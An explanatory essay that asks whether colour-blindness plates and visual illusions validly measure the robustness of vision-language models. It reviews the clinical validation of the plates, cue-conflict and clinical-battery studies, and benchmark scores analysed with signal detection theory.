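# Are colour-blindness plates and visual illusions valid tests of machine vision?

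## What do these tests measure in people, and what would make them valid for machines?

Doctors and psychologists devised colour-blindness plates and visual illusions to study human sight. An Ishihara plate, the best-known colour-blindness test, is a disc of coloured dots hiding a figure that people with normal colour vision can read and people with red-green deficiency misread or miss. A visual illusion is an image that reliably makes people see something that measurement contradicts, even when they know the truth. AI researchers now give both to vision-language models (VLMs), programs that take images and text and answer in text, and often treat the scores as a measure of how robust a model's vision is. Whether the scores measure this depends first on what the tests measure in people.

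### Cones and colour-vision deficiency

Colour vision begins with three types of cone, the cells in the retina that work in bright light. Each type contains a different pigment and responds best to short (S), medium (M) or long (L) wavelengths, loosely blue, green and red. A single cone can't distinguish colours because its response depends only on how many photons it catches, so a dim light at its best wavelength and a bright light at a wavelength it absorbs less well can produce the same signal (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, *Neuroscience*, 2001). The visual system detects colour by comparing the responses of different cone types.

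The eye therefore reduces a light to three numbers, its catches in the L, M and S cones. A person with all three cone types can tell a light with catches of (60, 40, 20) from one with catches of (30, 40, 20). A person without L cones gets (40, 20) from both, and the brain cannot restore the difference afterwards. Cambridge Research Systems' *A brief introduction to colour vision and deficiencies* describes how test designers use this by picking colours that match in two cone types and differ only in the third.

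People who lack a cone type are dichromats. Those without L cones have protanopia and those without M cones have deuteranopia; according to the National Eye Institute's *Types of Color Vision Deficiency*, neither group can tell red from green at all. Those without S cones have tritanopia, which is rare, and confuse blue with green and yellow with pink. Many more people are anomalous trichromats, who have all three cone types, but one has an altered pigment. That cone type's sensitivity overlaps too much with that of a neighbouring type, which usually weakens the red-green comparison without abolishing it. Clinicians use "protan" for L-cone defects and "deutan" for M-cone defects, whether the cone type is missing or its pigment is altered.

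Estimates of how many men are dichromats vary. Purves and colleagues put the figure at 5–6% of American men. The National Academies' *Classification of Color Vision Defects*, which classifies people with colour deficiencies by how they match coloured lights, gives 2–3% for dichromats and about 7% for anomalous trichromats. The lower figure for dichromats looks better documented. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *A simple color blind test* puts red-green deficiency of any kind at about 0.5% of women.

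### How a plate works

A person who could not tell red from green might still read a red 8 printed on green paper, because the two inks would probably differ in lightness and the outline of the digit would show as an edge. In the 1870s, Jakob Stilling introduced plates that break up both the figure and its background into separate dots. Shinobu Ishihara of the University of Tokyo published his own set in 1917. The dots vary in size and lightness across the whole disc, so neither property marks out the figure. Colour is the only systematic difference left, according to the National Research Council's *Procedures for Testing Color Vision* (1981). The designer chooses pseudo-isochromatic colours, which look different to people with normal colour vision but alike to people with a given deficiency.

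Some plates hide two figures at once. On one famous example normal viewers read 8 and red-green deficient viewers read 3. WebExhibits' *How do doctors test for color vision deficiency?* builds a plate of this sort step by step:

1. Start with dots in random shades of grey.
2. Tint some of them along the yellow-blue axis so that they form one digit, which red-green deficient viewers can see.
3. Tint dots along the red-green axis so that they form another digit, and make this one stronger.

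A viewer with normal colour vision gets both the red-green and yellow-blue signals and reports the digit carried by the stronger one, while a red-green deficient viewer gets only the yellow-blue digit and reports that. Neither is guessing, so a confident "3" is more informative to an examiner than no answer.

In practice, the plate separates normal from colour-deficient viewers very cleanly. *A proposed correction in the weighted method to score the Ishihara test* (Miquilini, Ratis and colleagues, 2019) reports that all 60 people with normal colour vision read it correctly, compared with 3 of 42 protans and 1 of 65 deutans. According to the scoring sheet in TTUHSC El Paso's *Ishihara's Test for Color Deficiency* (2023), a person with total colour blindness should see no digit on the plate. This is a useful check on the design, because such a person could read the digit if it differed from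 its background in lightness.

Not every plate works so well. Only 16 of the 60 normal viewers got every plate right, and on some plates a quarter to a third of them made errors. The scoring rules allow for this. In the 38-plate edition, the National Research Council notes, up to four errors still count as normal and eight or more count as deficient. A perfect score is therefore the wrong standard for "human performance" on the full set.

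The first plate shows a 12 made of dots, in colours that everyone with passable eyesight can read. If a patient misses it, the examiner should stop the test. A person who reads it has shown that they know their numerals, see sharply enough, and can separate a shape from its background by grouping scattered elements of similar colour (figure-ground segregation). If the same person then fails to read the 8 on a later plate, the most likely remaining cause is difficulty telling hues apart. Examiners also place the plates 75 centimetres away and show each for about three seconds. They use daylight or a lamp that imitates it, because deutans make fewer errors under ordinary tungsten bulbs and may pass.

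### What an illusion reveals

The Müller-Lyer figure has two lines of equal length. One has arrowheads at its ends, with fins that fold back along the line, and the other has fins that spread outwards. The line with the outward fins looks longer, even to people who have measured both lines and know they are equal.

This persistence interests vision scientists because a mistake caused by a false belief would disappear once the viewer measured the lines. An illusion that survives measurement must arise in visual processing that the viewer's knowledge does not reach, and it may reflect an assumption built into that processing. The psychologist Richard Gregory proposed in the 1960s that the fins act as depth cues, like the corners of a room or a building, and that the visual system enlarges whatever it takes to be further away. His account remains contested. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*,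 mentions a long-running argument over whether culture affects the illusion, and compares illusions to error messages in programming, which can be more informative than a passed check.

Plates and illusions therefore need different scoring. The normal human answer to the 8 plate is correct, but the normal human impression of the Müller-Lyer lines is false. A model that calls the lines "equal" is accurate, but it responds either unlike a person or like one who knows the illusion. Ullman, who tried ten illusions on eight VLMs in December 2024, marked their answers as human-like or not, rather than right or wrong.

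### How a VLM turns a plate into an answer

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, is a convenient worked example because its dimensions are public. Newer models accept larger images, and many companies don't publish the details, but most of these models follow the same order of steps.

Suppose the plate is a square image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with each pixel stored as three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Software first shrinks the image to 336 by 336, so a dot that was 30 pixels wide is now about ten. It then cuts the image into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, each of which the model processes as a single unit. A patch covers roughly one dot and parts of its neighbours, so no single patch contains the whole 8.

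The vision encoder turns every patch into a list of 1,024 numbers. Over many layers, it mixes information between the lists. This is the first stage at which dots on opposite sides of the disc can be treated as parts of one figure. A small network called the projection then converts each list into the format of the language model (4,096 numbers in the smaller version). The language model takes these 576 lists together with the question "What number do you see?" and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. If "8" has the highest probability, the model answers 8.

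The red-green difference is present in the pixel values from the start, so a VLM has no counterpart to a missing cone. It also has whatever its language model learned from text. Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues (2025) gave plates to six VLMs, including GPT-4o, and found that all six could explain what the Ishihara test is for (*Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods for Color*).

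### Robustness and validity

Robustness means still getting the right answer when an image changes in ways that don't alter that answer. It is always robustness to a particular change, such as blur, a new camera angle or a busy background. Measuring it takes two scores, one on the changed images and one on a clean control, which is the same set of items without the change. Suppose a model names 90 of 100 plain black digits, but only 45 of those 90 after a designer redraws them in coloured dots. It can no longer name half of the digits it named before. If it had named only 45 of the plain digits, and then the same 45 in dots, its score on the dotted set would be the same but would not be evidence against its robustness.

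Validity is a property of tests. The National Research Council describes it as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and distinguishes it from reliability, which is whether the test gives the same result when repeated. Psychologists divide validity into narrower types.

- **Construct validity** is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The plates have it for red-green deficiency because their verdicts agree with those of the anomaloscope, an instrument on which a person mixes red and green light to match a yellow.
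- **Predictive validity** is whether a score forecasts performance on what one cares about outside the test. The plates would have it for railway work if people who failed them also misread signals.
- **Incremental validity** is whether a test adds information that existing tests do not already give. The plates have it over the letter chart, since people with red-green deficiency usually read letters as well as anyone.

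A test can do well on one of these and poorly on another. Jane Edmond, an ophthalmologist quoted by the American Academy of Ophthalmology, says that colour blindness barely affects everyday life, so even a perfect screen for it predicts little about how someone copes. For jobs with coloured signals, examiners have long used lantern tests, which show people the kind of lights they will have to name at work.

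The evidence for the plates' construct validity comes as a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters because most people have normal colour vision. If ten of 100 men are deficient, a worthless test that passes everybody would agree with the anomaloscope 90 times, but chance alone predicts those 90 agreements, so κ is 0. The Ishihara test is excellent for screening but doubtful for telling protans from deutans. For screening, the National Research Council lists three comparisons with the anomaloscope, with κ values of .95, .97 and 1.00. For telling protans from deutans, it lists four, with values from .10 to .70. These are lower largely because the plates leave many deficient people unclassified.

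A test's validity depends on the people tested as much as on its purpose. A US Navy plate called the F2 detects red-green deficiency well (κ = .90), but the National Research Council recommends it for that use only in young people without eye disease, because people whose colour defects come from illness fail it in other ways. A change of setting can also lower the agreement. One American set of plates scored .97 in the clinic and .90 in mass screening by the Air Force. Researchers who move such a test to a new format have reason to check it again, as *Criterion validity of five open-source app-based cognitive and sensory tasks* did for an app-based battery with Australian adults. WebExhibits warns that colours on a screen probably differ from those in a calibrated book, and a VLM only ever receives a plate as a digital file.

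A test is valid for a particular use in a particular population, and VLMs are very different from the people ophthalmologists studied. When a person reads the 12 and misses the 8, a cone defect is a safe inference because people are otherwise so alike. Nearly everyone who can group the dots of one plate can group those of the next, but their cones vary. A VLM has no cones, so the same error must have another cause, and a κ of .95 from human patients doesn't show what it is. Ophthalmologists also validated the plates for a different purpose, screening for colour deficiency, and did not test how well anyone copes with visual clutter, the surrounding or overlapping patterns that make a target harder to pick out.

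Anyone who wants to use the plates on machines has to redo the validation by naming the ability being tested (figure-ground segregation by colour is one candidate), adding clean controls, and finding an independent measure of that ability to replace the anomaloscope. Predictive validity would require that models which do badly on the plates also do badly on, say, photographs of crowded shelves. Incremental validity would require that the plates improve that forecast beyond what ordinary image benchmarks already allow. All of this needs a decent number of observers. Miquilini and colleagues could test 167 separate people, but there are far fewer VLMs, and many of them share the same vision encoder. Developers also replace them within months, so a validation on one year's models may not hold for the next year's.

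## Why use tests made for human eyes on machines, and what speaks against it in principle?

Researchers who test VLMs with the plates can't rely on the plates' clinical validation, but most of their reasons have little to do with medicine.

### What borrowed tests offer

Photographs of a crowded shelf and a tidy one differ in lighting, camera angle and the objects themselves, so a drop in accuracy between them has many possible causes. A program that draws dot plates can keep all of these constant and change only the colour difference between figure and background. *ChromouVQA* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) adjusts colour distance, dot density and pattern geometry in Ishihara-style images, which gives a curve of accuracy against difficulty. The control isn't perfect, because thinning out the dots also makes them trace the figure's outline more coarsely.

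A model's 70% on an unfamiliar test means little until one knows whether people get 72% or 99%. Many clinical tests come with published norms, and Hayashi and colleagues point out that a century of clinical work has already established which digit each kind of viewer reports, so researchers don't need to collect new human ratings. But the comparison is fair only if people and machines are tested under similar conditions, and a patient may see a plate for three seconds, while a program receives a file. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) revisited an earlier finding that people and networks differ in how they recognise objects, and found that the difference no longer held once conditions were more equal.

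Generated images also help against contamination, the presence of test images or their answers in a model's training data. Ishihara's plates are easy to find online, and a model may answer "8" from memory. It cannot have memorised a newly generated plate, but it may still recognise the format and guess that the disc hides a number.

Finally, a designer can make an image in which two cues conflict. In an ordinary photograph, a cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so the correct answer "cat" doesn't show which of the two the model used. If the outline and the fur belong to different animals, the model's answer shows which one it used.

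### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, built such images to settle a dispute about convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time. Many researchers thought these networks recognised objects by shape, but a few findings suggested they relied on surface texture. When texture was removed, the networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on edge drawings. This didn't settle the dispute, because the networks had been trained on photographs and might have done badly simply because drawings were unfamiliar.

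The team therefore used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures such as elephant skin. As a control, they kept only pictures that all four networks already classified correctly. From these they made 1,280 mixed images, including a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

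People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions asked which object they saw and told them there was no right or wrong answer. The networks, which had trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, classified the same images into the same 16 categories. The researchers then calculated

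shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

and left out answers that matched neither cue. People's shape share was 95.9%. AlexNet's was 42.9%, GoogLeNet's 31.2%, ResNet-50's 22.1% and VGG-16's 17.2%. In the paper's own example, ResNet-50 gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71.1% for the untouched photograph, and "Indian elephant" 63.9% after the change of skin. A substantial fraction of the mixed images were hard for people and networks alike, and wrong answers drop out of the formula. The share therefore describes what an observer relied on when it recognised one of the two objects, and says nothing about how often it recognised either.

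The experiment also led to an explanation. A network that could only use windows of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70% of the time, so a network can get a long way on those photographs without using overall shape at all. The researchers then retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue. Its shape share rose from 22% to 81%. The architecture was the same, so the texture bias came largely from the training images. (The retrained network also coped better with most distortions, although whether the shape preference was the reason is a separate question.)

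All these networks are now outdated. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, still listed reliance on texture as one way deep networks differ from people. In a reply printed with that article, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos objected that some newer networks were already about as shape-biased as people. They cited work on a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters but gave no percentage. Neither the original figures nor their objection covers the VLMs of 2025 and 2026.

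### Controlled experiments against large image sets

Bowers and colleagues dispute the popular claim that deep networks are the best available models of human vision. Its supporters cite the networks' accuracy on large image sets and how well they predict human errors and brain recordings. The images in such studies differ in many ways at once, and researchers average over all the differences. Bowers and colleagues instead want controlled experiments that vary one property of the image and compare the results, as Geirhos and colleagues did with texture. Bowers and colleagues criticise Brain-Score, a well-known leaderboard, for taking data from a study that altered images in 17 ways and averaging over all 17, which hides the effect of each alteration.

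Bowers and colleagues argue that good predictions don't show that two systems work alike. A digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly but has none of its parts. They also describe experiments in which some of them added pixels to photographs at positions that correlated with the object's category. Networks learned to classify the photographs by these pixels and ignored the objects, even when the cue was a single pixel that a person could hardly see. In later simulations, networks that relied on added patches could match recordings from monkey visual cortex about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs, if the researchers placed the patches suitably.

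A high average also gives little guidance on what to change, whereas the cue-conflict result led directly to a new training set. Finally, they object that benchmarks of photographs exclude psychological models that can't take photographs as input. That matters for theories of human vision but hardly for VLMs, which all accept images.

The article drew many published replies. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos accept many of the failures but regard each as a snapshot of a fast-changing technology. They aren't surprised that networks trained to label still photographs fail psychological tests, and they want models that both predict and explain. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, look for the remedy in training data and learning algorithms. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework for psychology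 that can still accommodate individual phenomena.

Two other replies concern borrowed tests more directly. Yovel and Abudarham argue that psychologists should run their classic manipulations on networks. For example, turning faces upside down makes them disproportionately hard to recognise, both for people and for some networks. Researchers can also control everything a network has ever seen, which is impossible with a person, and so find out which experience produces the effect. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, who side with Bowers, report a difference between brains and networks in the response to clutter. In higher visual areas of the human brain, the response to a pair of objects is close to the average of the responses to each object alone, but this wasn't true of the networks they examined.

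In their response, Bowers and colleagues deny that they ever proposed giving up on deep networks, and note with some surprise that few of their critics discussed the difference between controlled and prediction-based studies. They call for *severe testing*, meaning experiments that a model will probably fail if, and only if, it is wrong in the relevant way. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post that continues the debate, describes one such test. Researchers keep the parts of a figure the same but swap the upper and lower ones. People then change their classification, but the network doesn't. The post also reports the complaint that peer review rewards studies that find similarities between networks and people.

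Bowers and colleagues seem right on the narrow point, and the replies mostly don't refute it. However, it supports using plates and illusions only under certain conditions. A score averaged over hundreds of assorted plates is no more a controlled experiment than a score averaged over photographs. Michael Spratling, a computer scientist who shares many of the criticisms, predicts that AI developers would reduce any controlled experiment to a single number to rank their models. If that happens to the plates, they lose their main advantage over photographs. The debate was also about whether networks resemble human vision, with little discussion of robustness, and most of the evidence came from image classifiers.

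### Whole clinical batteries

*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) tests VLMs much as a clinic tests patients. Between August and November 2024, researchers using the University of Auckland's clinical test library gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51 tests containing 1,586 images. Of these tests, 29 came from clinical batteries and 22 from experimental psychology. The models had to name a drawing, say whether two figures matched, pick the picture most like a target, or answer yes or no to questions such as whether two lines were parallel. Human norms came from the published batteries for 24 tests and from 60 people recruited online for the rest. To limit contamination, the researchers digitised six tests from proprietary batteries that aren't available online and generated another 22 with code.

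They also used the clinical definition of impairment, a score more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet met this definition on 18 of 50 tests and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16 (one test had no published standard deviation). If scores followed a normal curve, a healthy adult would meet it on about one test in 50. The models scored more than two standard deviations above the human average on only one or two tests.

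The pattern of failures is more interesting than their number. The models named objects and silhouettes as well as people or better, but did badly when they had to compare line lengths or circle sizes, or handle overlapping objects. The battery includes a clean control for overlap, because it shows the same letters and simple shapes both apart and overlapping. The models matched people when the items stood apart and did considerably worse when they overlapped. This comparison is the part of the study closest to a test of visual clutter.

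Some of the verdicts are based on very few answers. One battery has five trials per test, because its designers wanted a quick check for patients. If healthy adults averaged 96% on such a test with a standard deviation of 8 points, the cut-off would be 80%, and two mistakes would count as a clinical deficit. Most of the naming tasks are in the tests of object recognition, where the models did best, so part of the gap in performance may reflect the difference between naming and comparing rather than between complex and simple vision. The researchers left colour, crowding and illusions to future work, so the study has no direct bearing on Ishihara plates.

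The paper also doesn't cover any model later than 2024. It suggests that the deficits may come from learning vision from captioned pictures, since captions rarely mention which of two lines is longer. If so, the paper predicts that incremental updates to such models won't remove the deficits. Rerunning the battery on 2026 models would test that prediction.

### Cameras have no cones

Ishihara chose the colours of his plates to detect a defect in the cones. A vision-language model has no cones, so it can't have that defect, and a model that misreads the 8 on a plate isn't colour-blind in any ordinary sense.

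Zhang and colleagues accept this objection. They say they borrow the design "not for their medical use in color-vision testing" but because it makes good camouflage that they can adjust. They add colour combinations that don't come from Ishihara's plates, and they fill the figures with polygons, crosses and stars as well as dots. This answers the objection, but it makes theirs a new test of figure-ground segregation that only looks like a colour-vision test. They therefore can't appeal to the plates' agreement with the anomaloscope, which belongs to the medical use.

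Hayashi and colleagues tell a VLM that it has a colour-vision deficiency, such as protanopia, and check whether it reports the digit that a person with that deficiency would see. Their concern is practical, since a navigation assistant that tells a colour-deficient traveller to take the green line may be no help. Plates tuned to human cones are the right instrument for this because the question is about human viewers rather than robustness.

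### Different observers, different weak points

Doctors and psychologists chose these tests because people often get them wrong, or because brain damage makes people fail them. Machines may fail at different things, so a model could pass every one of these tests and still have serious weaknesses that none of them detects. The VLMs of 2024 had trouble comparing line lengths, which healthy adults do without effort, and the networks that classified images by a single planted pixel had a fault that no test for human patients would look for.

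A defender can reply that a test doesn't have to target a machine's worst weakness to find a real one, and the overlapping letters are a fair example. That is a good reason to draw conclusions from failures but a weaker one for drawing them from passes, because people's ideas about what a task requires come from how people do it, and a machine may do it differently.

Funke and colleagues tested whether a network could tell closed outlines from open ones in images that also contained distracting line fragments. People are thought to do this by following the line around, and the team expected networks to struggle. A ResNet-50 that they trained on the task scored 99.95%, against about 88% for people. This score did not show that the network had learned what a closed outline is. When the team tested it on 15 variations of the images without further training, accuracy fell almost to chance on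 some of them, for example when they changed the width or colour of the lines.

They also trained a network that could only use windows of 33 by 33 pixels, too small to follow the outline around, and it still scored close to 90%. The distracting fragments all had long edges, so a short edge with a loose end was a strong sign of an open outline, and a network could find such an edge without looking at the rest of the picture. Further checks suggested that ResNet-50 didn't depend heavily on this cue, so its method remained unclear. Conversely, they warn that a model may perform differently from people and still have a similar underlying ability.

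This matters for dot plates because one reason Zhang and colleagues give for using them is that an observer must combine faint colour differences across the whole image to read one. That seems true to a person, but Funke and colleagues had thought the same about closed outlines. One way to check would be to train a network limited to small windows of the image on the plates.

### Human-like or correct?

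The cue-conflict images have no correct answer. A cat's outline filled with elephant skin is neither animal, and the human shape share of 95.9% doesn't make shape the right choice. The Müller-Lyer lines do have a correct answer, which is that they are equal in length, but people see one as longer. On either test, a model can score higher for resembling people without seeing any better.

The clinical study mixes the two goals. Most of its tests have a right answer, but a few check whether a model shares a human bias, such as paying more attention to some changes in a shape than to others of equal size. A model without the bias would look less human on these tests but might see just as well. The study also notes that a model could write a short program to compare line lengths, and counts this as a departure from human-like cognition. That is correct, but it doesn't matter to someone who only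 needs to know which line is longer.

For engineering purposes, Spratling would leave detailed comparisons with psychology until later and first test whether models cope with changed viewing conditions, reject kinds of objects they have never seen, and withstand images altered by an attacker. The philosophers Veit and Browning add that different mechanisms can produce the same ability, so a network can be a poor model of human sight and still be very useful.

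The two goals coincide for many items. On the 8 plate, and with overlapping letters, the normal human answer is also the true one, so a researcher can count errors without deciding which goal the test serves. Resembling people can also be useful in itself. For example, an assistant that describes a picture to someone may need to predict how the picture will look to that person. But robustness means continuing to give the right answer, so only items that have a right answer can measure it. Shape shares and susceptibility to illusions can't measure robustness, however closely a model's figures match those of people.

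## How do models score on colour-blindness plates?

Pairing each plate with a clean control can in principle measure robustness. In *ColorBlindnessEval*, Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created 500 such pairs and tested nine VLMs from 2024 on them. GPT-4o named 96.2% of the numbers on the clean versions and 30.8% on the plates. Hayashi and colleagues tested GPT-4o on Ishihara's own plates, and it scored 90.5%. The 30.8% and 90.5% figures can both be right because the two studies used different plates, questions and scoring.

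### Five hundred generated plates

Ling's program prints a number from 0 to 99 in black Arial on a white background. It then fills a disc with circles of random size and position, discarding any that overlap an earlier one. It gives circles that fall on the printed digits a foreground colour and the rest a background colour. The team sampled the colours from Ishihara's numeral plates, grouped them into five sets, and made 100 plates with each set. The clean control keeps only the dots that form the number.

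Each model was told that the image was an Ishihara plate and asked for only the number. Random guessing would score about 1%. GPT-4o-mini read 34.4% of the plates correctly, slightly more than GPT-4o, although a gap that small on 500 plates could be chance. No other model reached 10%. Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, read 97.2% of the clean numbers but only 7.6% of the plates. Claude 3 Haiku read only 12.4% of the clean numbers and the smaller Llama 3.2 model read 31.4%, so their near-zero scores on the plates are weak evidence that clutter is a particular problem for them.

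Larger models did no better. The Qwen2-VL version with 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) read 9.8% of the plates, and the one with 72 billion read 3.6%. Llama 3.2 scored about 3% at both 11 and 90 billion parameters. All three Qwen models did slightly worse when shown an example plate before the question. Models tended to do best on the first colour set and worst on the third, which Ling and colleagues attribute to the contrast between figure and background.

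A font change that would hardly trouble a person can lower a model's score even when the image has no clutter. When the team redrew the images in DejaVu Sans, the Qwen models' plate scores had little room to fall, but Qwen2-VL-7B's score on the clean versions dropped from 97.2% to 70.4%. Researchers who draw plates in a new font therefore need new clean controls too.

Twenty people without colour blindness took an online quiz with ten of the plates and their clean controls. They averaged 89% on the plates and 97% on the controls. On the same ten plates, GPT-4o-mini got three right, GPT-4o got two, and no other model got more than one.

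Ten plates allow only a rough estimate. A model that can read 31% of all such plates would still miss all ten about 2.5% of the time (0.69¹⁰). A 95% confidence interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so a score of zero out of ten is compatible with any true accuracy up to about 31%. The same method gives GPT-4o's two out of ten an interval from 3% to 56%. The top of that range is well below the human score of 89%, so the gap is real, but ten plates are too few to rank the models. With all 500 plates, the interval around GPT-4o's 30.8% narrows to about 27–35%.

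The human figure is also less reliable than 200 answers would suggest, because they all concern the same ten plates. One illegible plate would lower everyone's score by ten percentage points, more than the difference between 97% and 89%.

### Yes, no and d′

Ling and colleagues also asked yes/no questions about each plate, once with the correct number and once with a wrong number chosen at random. GPT-4o said yes to the correct number on 93.6% of the plates, but it also said yes to the wrong number on 44.6%. Qwen2-VL-72B said yes to 96.6% of the correct numbers and 92.4% of the wrong ones. It scored higher than GPT-4o on the correct numbers mostly because it said yes to nearly everything.

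Psychologists separate ability from this kind of answer bias with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that every question gives the observer some amount of internal evidence for "yes". The amount varies from plate to plate, but on average it is higher when the number is correct. The observer says yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold. A low threshold gives many hits (yes to a correct number), but also many false alarms (yes to a wrong one). The measure of ability, d′ or "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

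d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the observer can't tell correct numbers from wrong ones. If the evidence varies equally for correct and wrong numbers, moving the threshold changes both rates but not d′.

For GPT-4o, z(0.936) is 1.52 and z(0.446) is −0.14, which gives a d′ of 1.66. For Qwen2-VL-72B, d′ is 1.825 − 1.433, or 0.39. The measure of the threshold, c, is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed. It is 0 for an observer with no preference and negative for one who favours answering yes. GPT-4o's c is −0.69 and Qwen2-VL-72B's is −1.63.

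| Model | Names the number, clean control | Names the number, plate | Yes to correct number | Yes to wrong number | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.2% | 30.8% | 93.6% | 44.6% | 1.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.6% | 34.4% | 78.0% | 22.0% | 1.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.8% | 1.8% | 67.0% | 67.2% | −0.01 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 95.8% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 1.32 |
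| Qwen2-VL-7B | 97.2% | 7.6% | 54.8% | 46.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 91.6% | 3.6% | 96.6% | 92.4% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 31.4% | 3.0% | 57.6% | 33.2% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 51.0% | 3.2% | 10.8% | 7.2% | 0.22 |

Balance between yes and no answers is separate from ability, though Ling and colleagues take balanced scores on the two questions as a sign of it. GPT-4o-mini is perfectly balanced, but GPT-4o has a slightly higher d′ despite leaning towards yes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet said yes to two thirds of the numbers, whether they were right or wrong. Qwen2-VL-2B usually said no, and Ling and colleagues include it among the models that tend to do so regardless of the number, but 30 of its 31 yes answers were for the correct number. Its d′ is uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm, but the model also had the third-best score when it had to name the number itself.

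Answer bias can also change greatly while d′ stays low. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, one with the answer yes and one with no, cut Qwen2-VL-72B's yes answers from well over 90% to under 1% for both correct and wrong numbers. After the change of font, Qwen2-VL-7B went from answering yes about half the time to almost never doing so. On the clean controls, Qwen2-VL-72B had a high d′ of 3.8, but Qwen2-VL-2B answered no to 98% of the correct numbers, although it could name 95.8% of them when asked an open question. Someone who saw only Qwen2-VL-2B's yes/no scores might wrongly conclude that it couldn't read the numbers.

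GPT-4o accepted the right number on 94% of the plates but could name it on only 31%. These results are fairly consistent with each other. An observer with a d′ of 1.66 who has to pick the best-supported of 100 numbers will be right only about 22% of the time, because one of the 99 wrong numbers will often happen to have more evidence for it. For a d′ of 0.39 the figure is 2.5%, and Qwen2-VL-72B scored 3.6%. The calculation treats the numbers as independent, which isn't quite true because some, such as 20 and 29, share a digit.

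### Ishihara's own plates

Hayashi and colleagues used 25 plates from the 38-plate edition, choosing those that call for a number. They told each model what kind of colour vision to assume and asked what number it saw. People with normal colour vision see a number on 21 of the plates. When told to assume normal colour vision, GPT-4o got 19 of those 21 right, mPLUG-Owl3 15, LLaVA-NeXT 11, Qwen2.5-VL 6, Llama 3.2 3 and Phi-3.5 0. Because there were so few plates, the confidence interval for GPT-4o's score of 90.5% runs from about 70% to 99%. The team expected people to score 100%, but even people with normal colour vision don't always do so.

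The other four plates hide numbers that people with red-green deficiency can see and normal viewers can't. GPT-4o answered "74" to all four. The team left these plates out of the score because they have no correct number. If the 74s had counted as errors, GPT-4o would have scored 76%. Qwen2.5-VL answered "74" to 18 of the 25 plates, including the one where 74 is correct.

Seventeen of the plates have a correct answer for simulated protanopia, and no model got more than four of them right with the basic prompt. mPLUG-Owl3 and LLaVA-NeXT each got one right, the plate showing 12, which every viewer can read. GPT-4o correctly changed its answer to 3 on the plate showing 8, but it got only four plates right for protanopia and one for deuteranopia. Adding a short description of the condition or an example plate did not consistently improve the scores.

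The models' confidence followed the same pattern. Hayashi and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. Although the prompt had assigned protanopia to mPLUG-Owl3, the model's perplexity averaged 3.8 on the digits that people with normal colour vision see and about 70 on the digits that protanopes see.

In another task, models received a plate and a reported number and had to name the viewer's type of colour vision. Qwen2.5-VL was right for 86.2% of the protanopic answers and 4.0% of the normal ones. The 86.2% seems to come from answering "protanopia" almost every time, much as Qwen2-VL-72B tended to answer yes, though Hayashi and colleagues interpret it as good performance on protanopia.

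Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, shows that much newer models still have trouble with this kind of role-play. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol took a version of the Farnsworth D-15 test, in which the viewer arranges 15 coloured caps by hue. People with each deficiency make characteristic mistakes in the order. Chen told the models which deficiency to role-play and counted how many of each model's 60 arrangements had the right pattern. Claude got 44, Gemini 37 and GPT-6 Sol 13. Giving a fixed textbook order for each deficiency would get all 60. Gemini and Claude got all 20 deutan arrangements right, but Gemini got only two of the 20 protan ones and Claude seven, mostly because they gave the deutan order instead. When Chen changed the colours in the image to match each deficiency and assigned no role, the models scored between 54 and 59.

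A model that still reads 8 when told to be protanopic has correctly read the image it received, so none of this counts against its robustness.

### Multiple choice and freshly drawn plates

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes 157 generated plates in a wider test of colour understanding. Each plate hides a number or a short string of letters, and the model chooses its answer from a list. GPT-4o scored 58.6% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 49.6%. Most of the open models scored between 17% and 30%, roughly what guessing among four options would give. Three people, who each answered 50 questions per task, averaged 94.0%.

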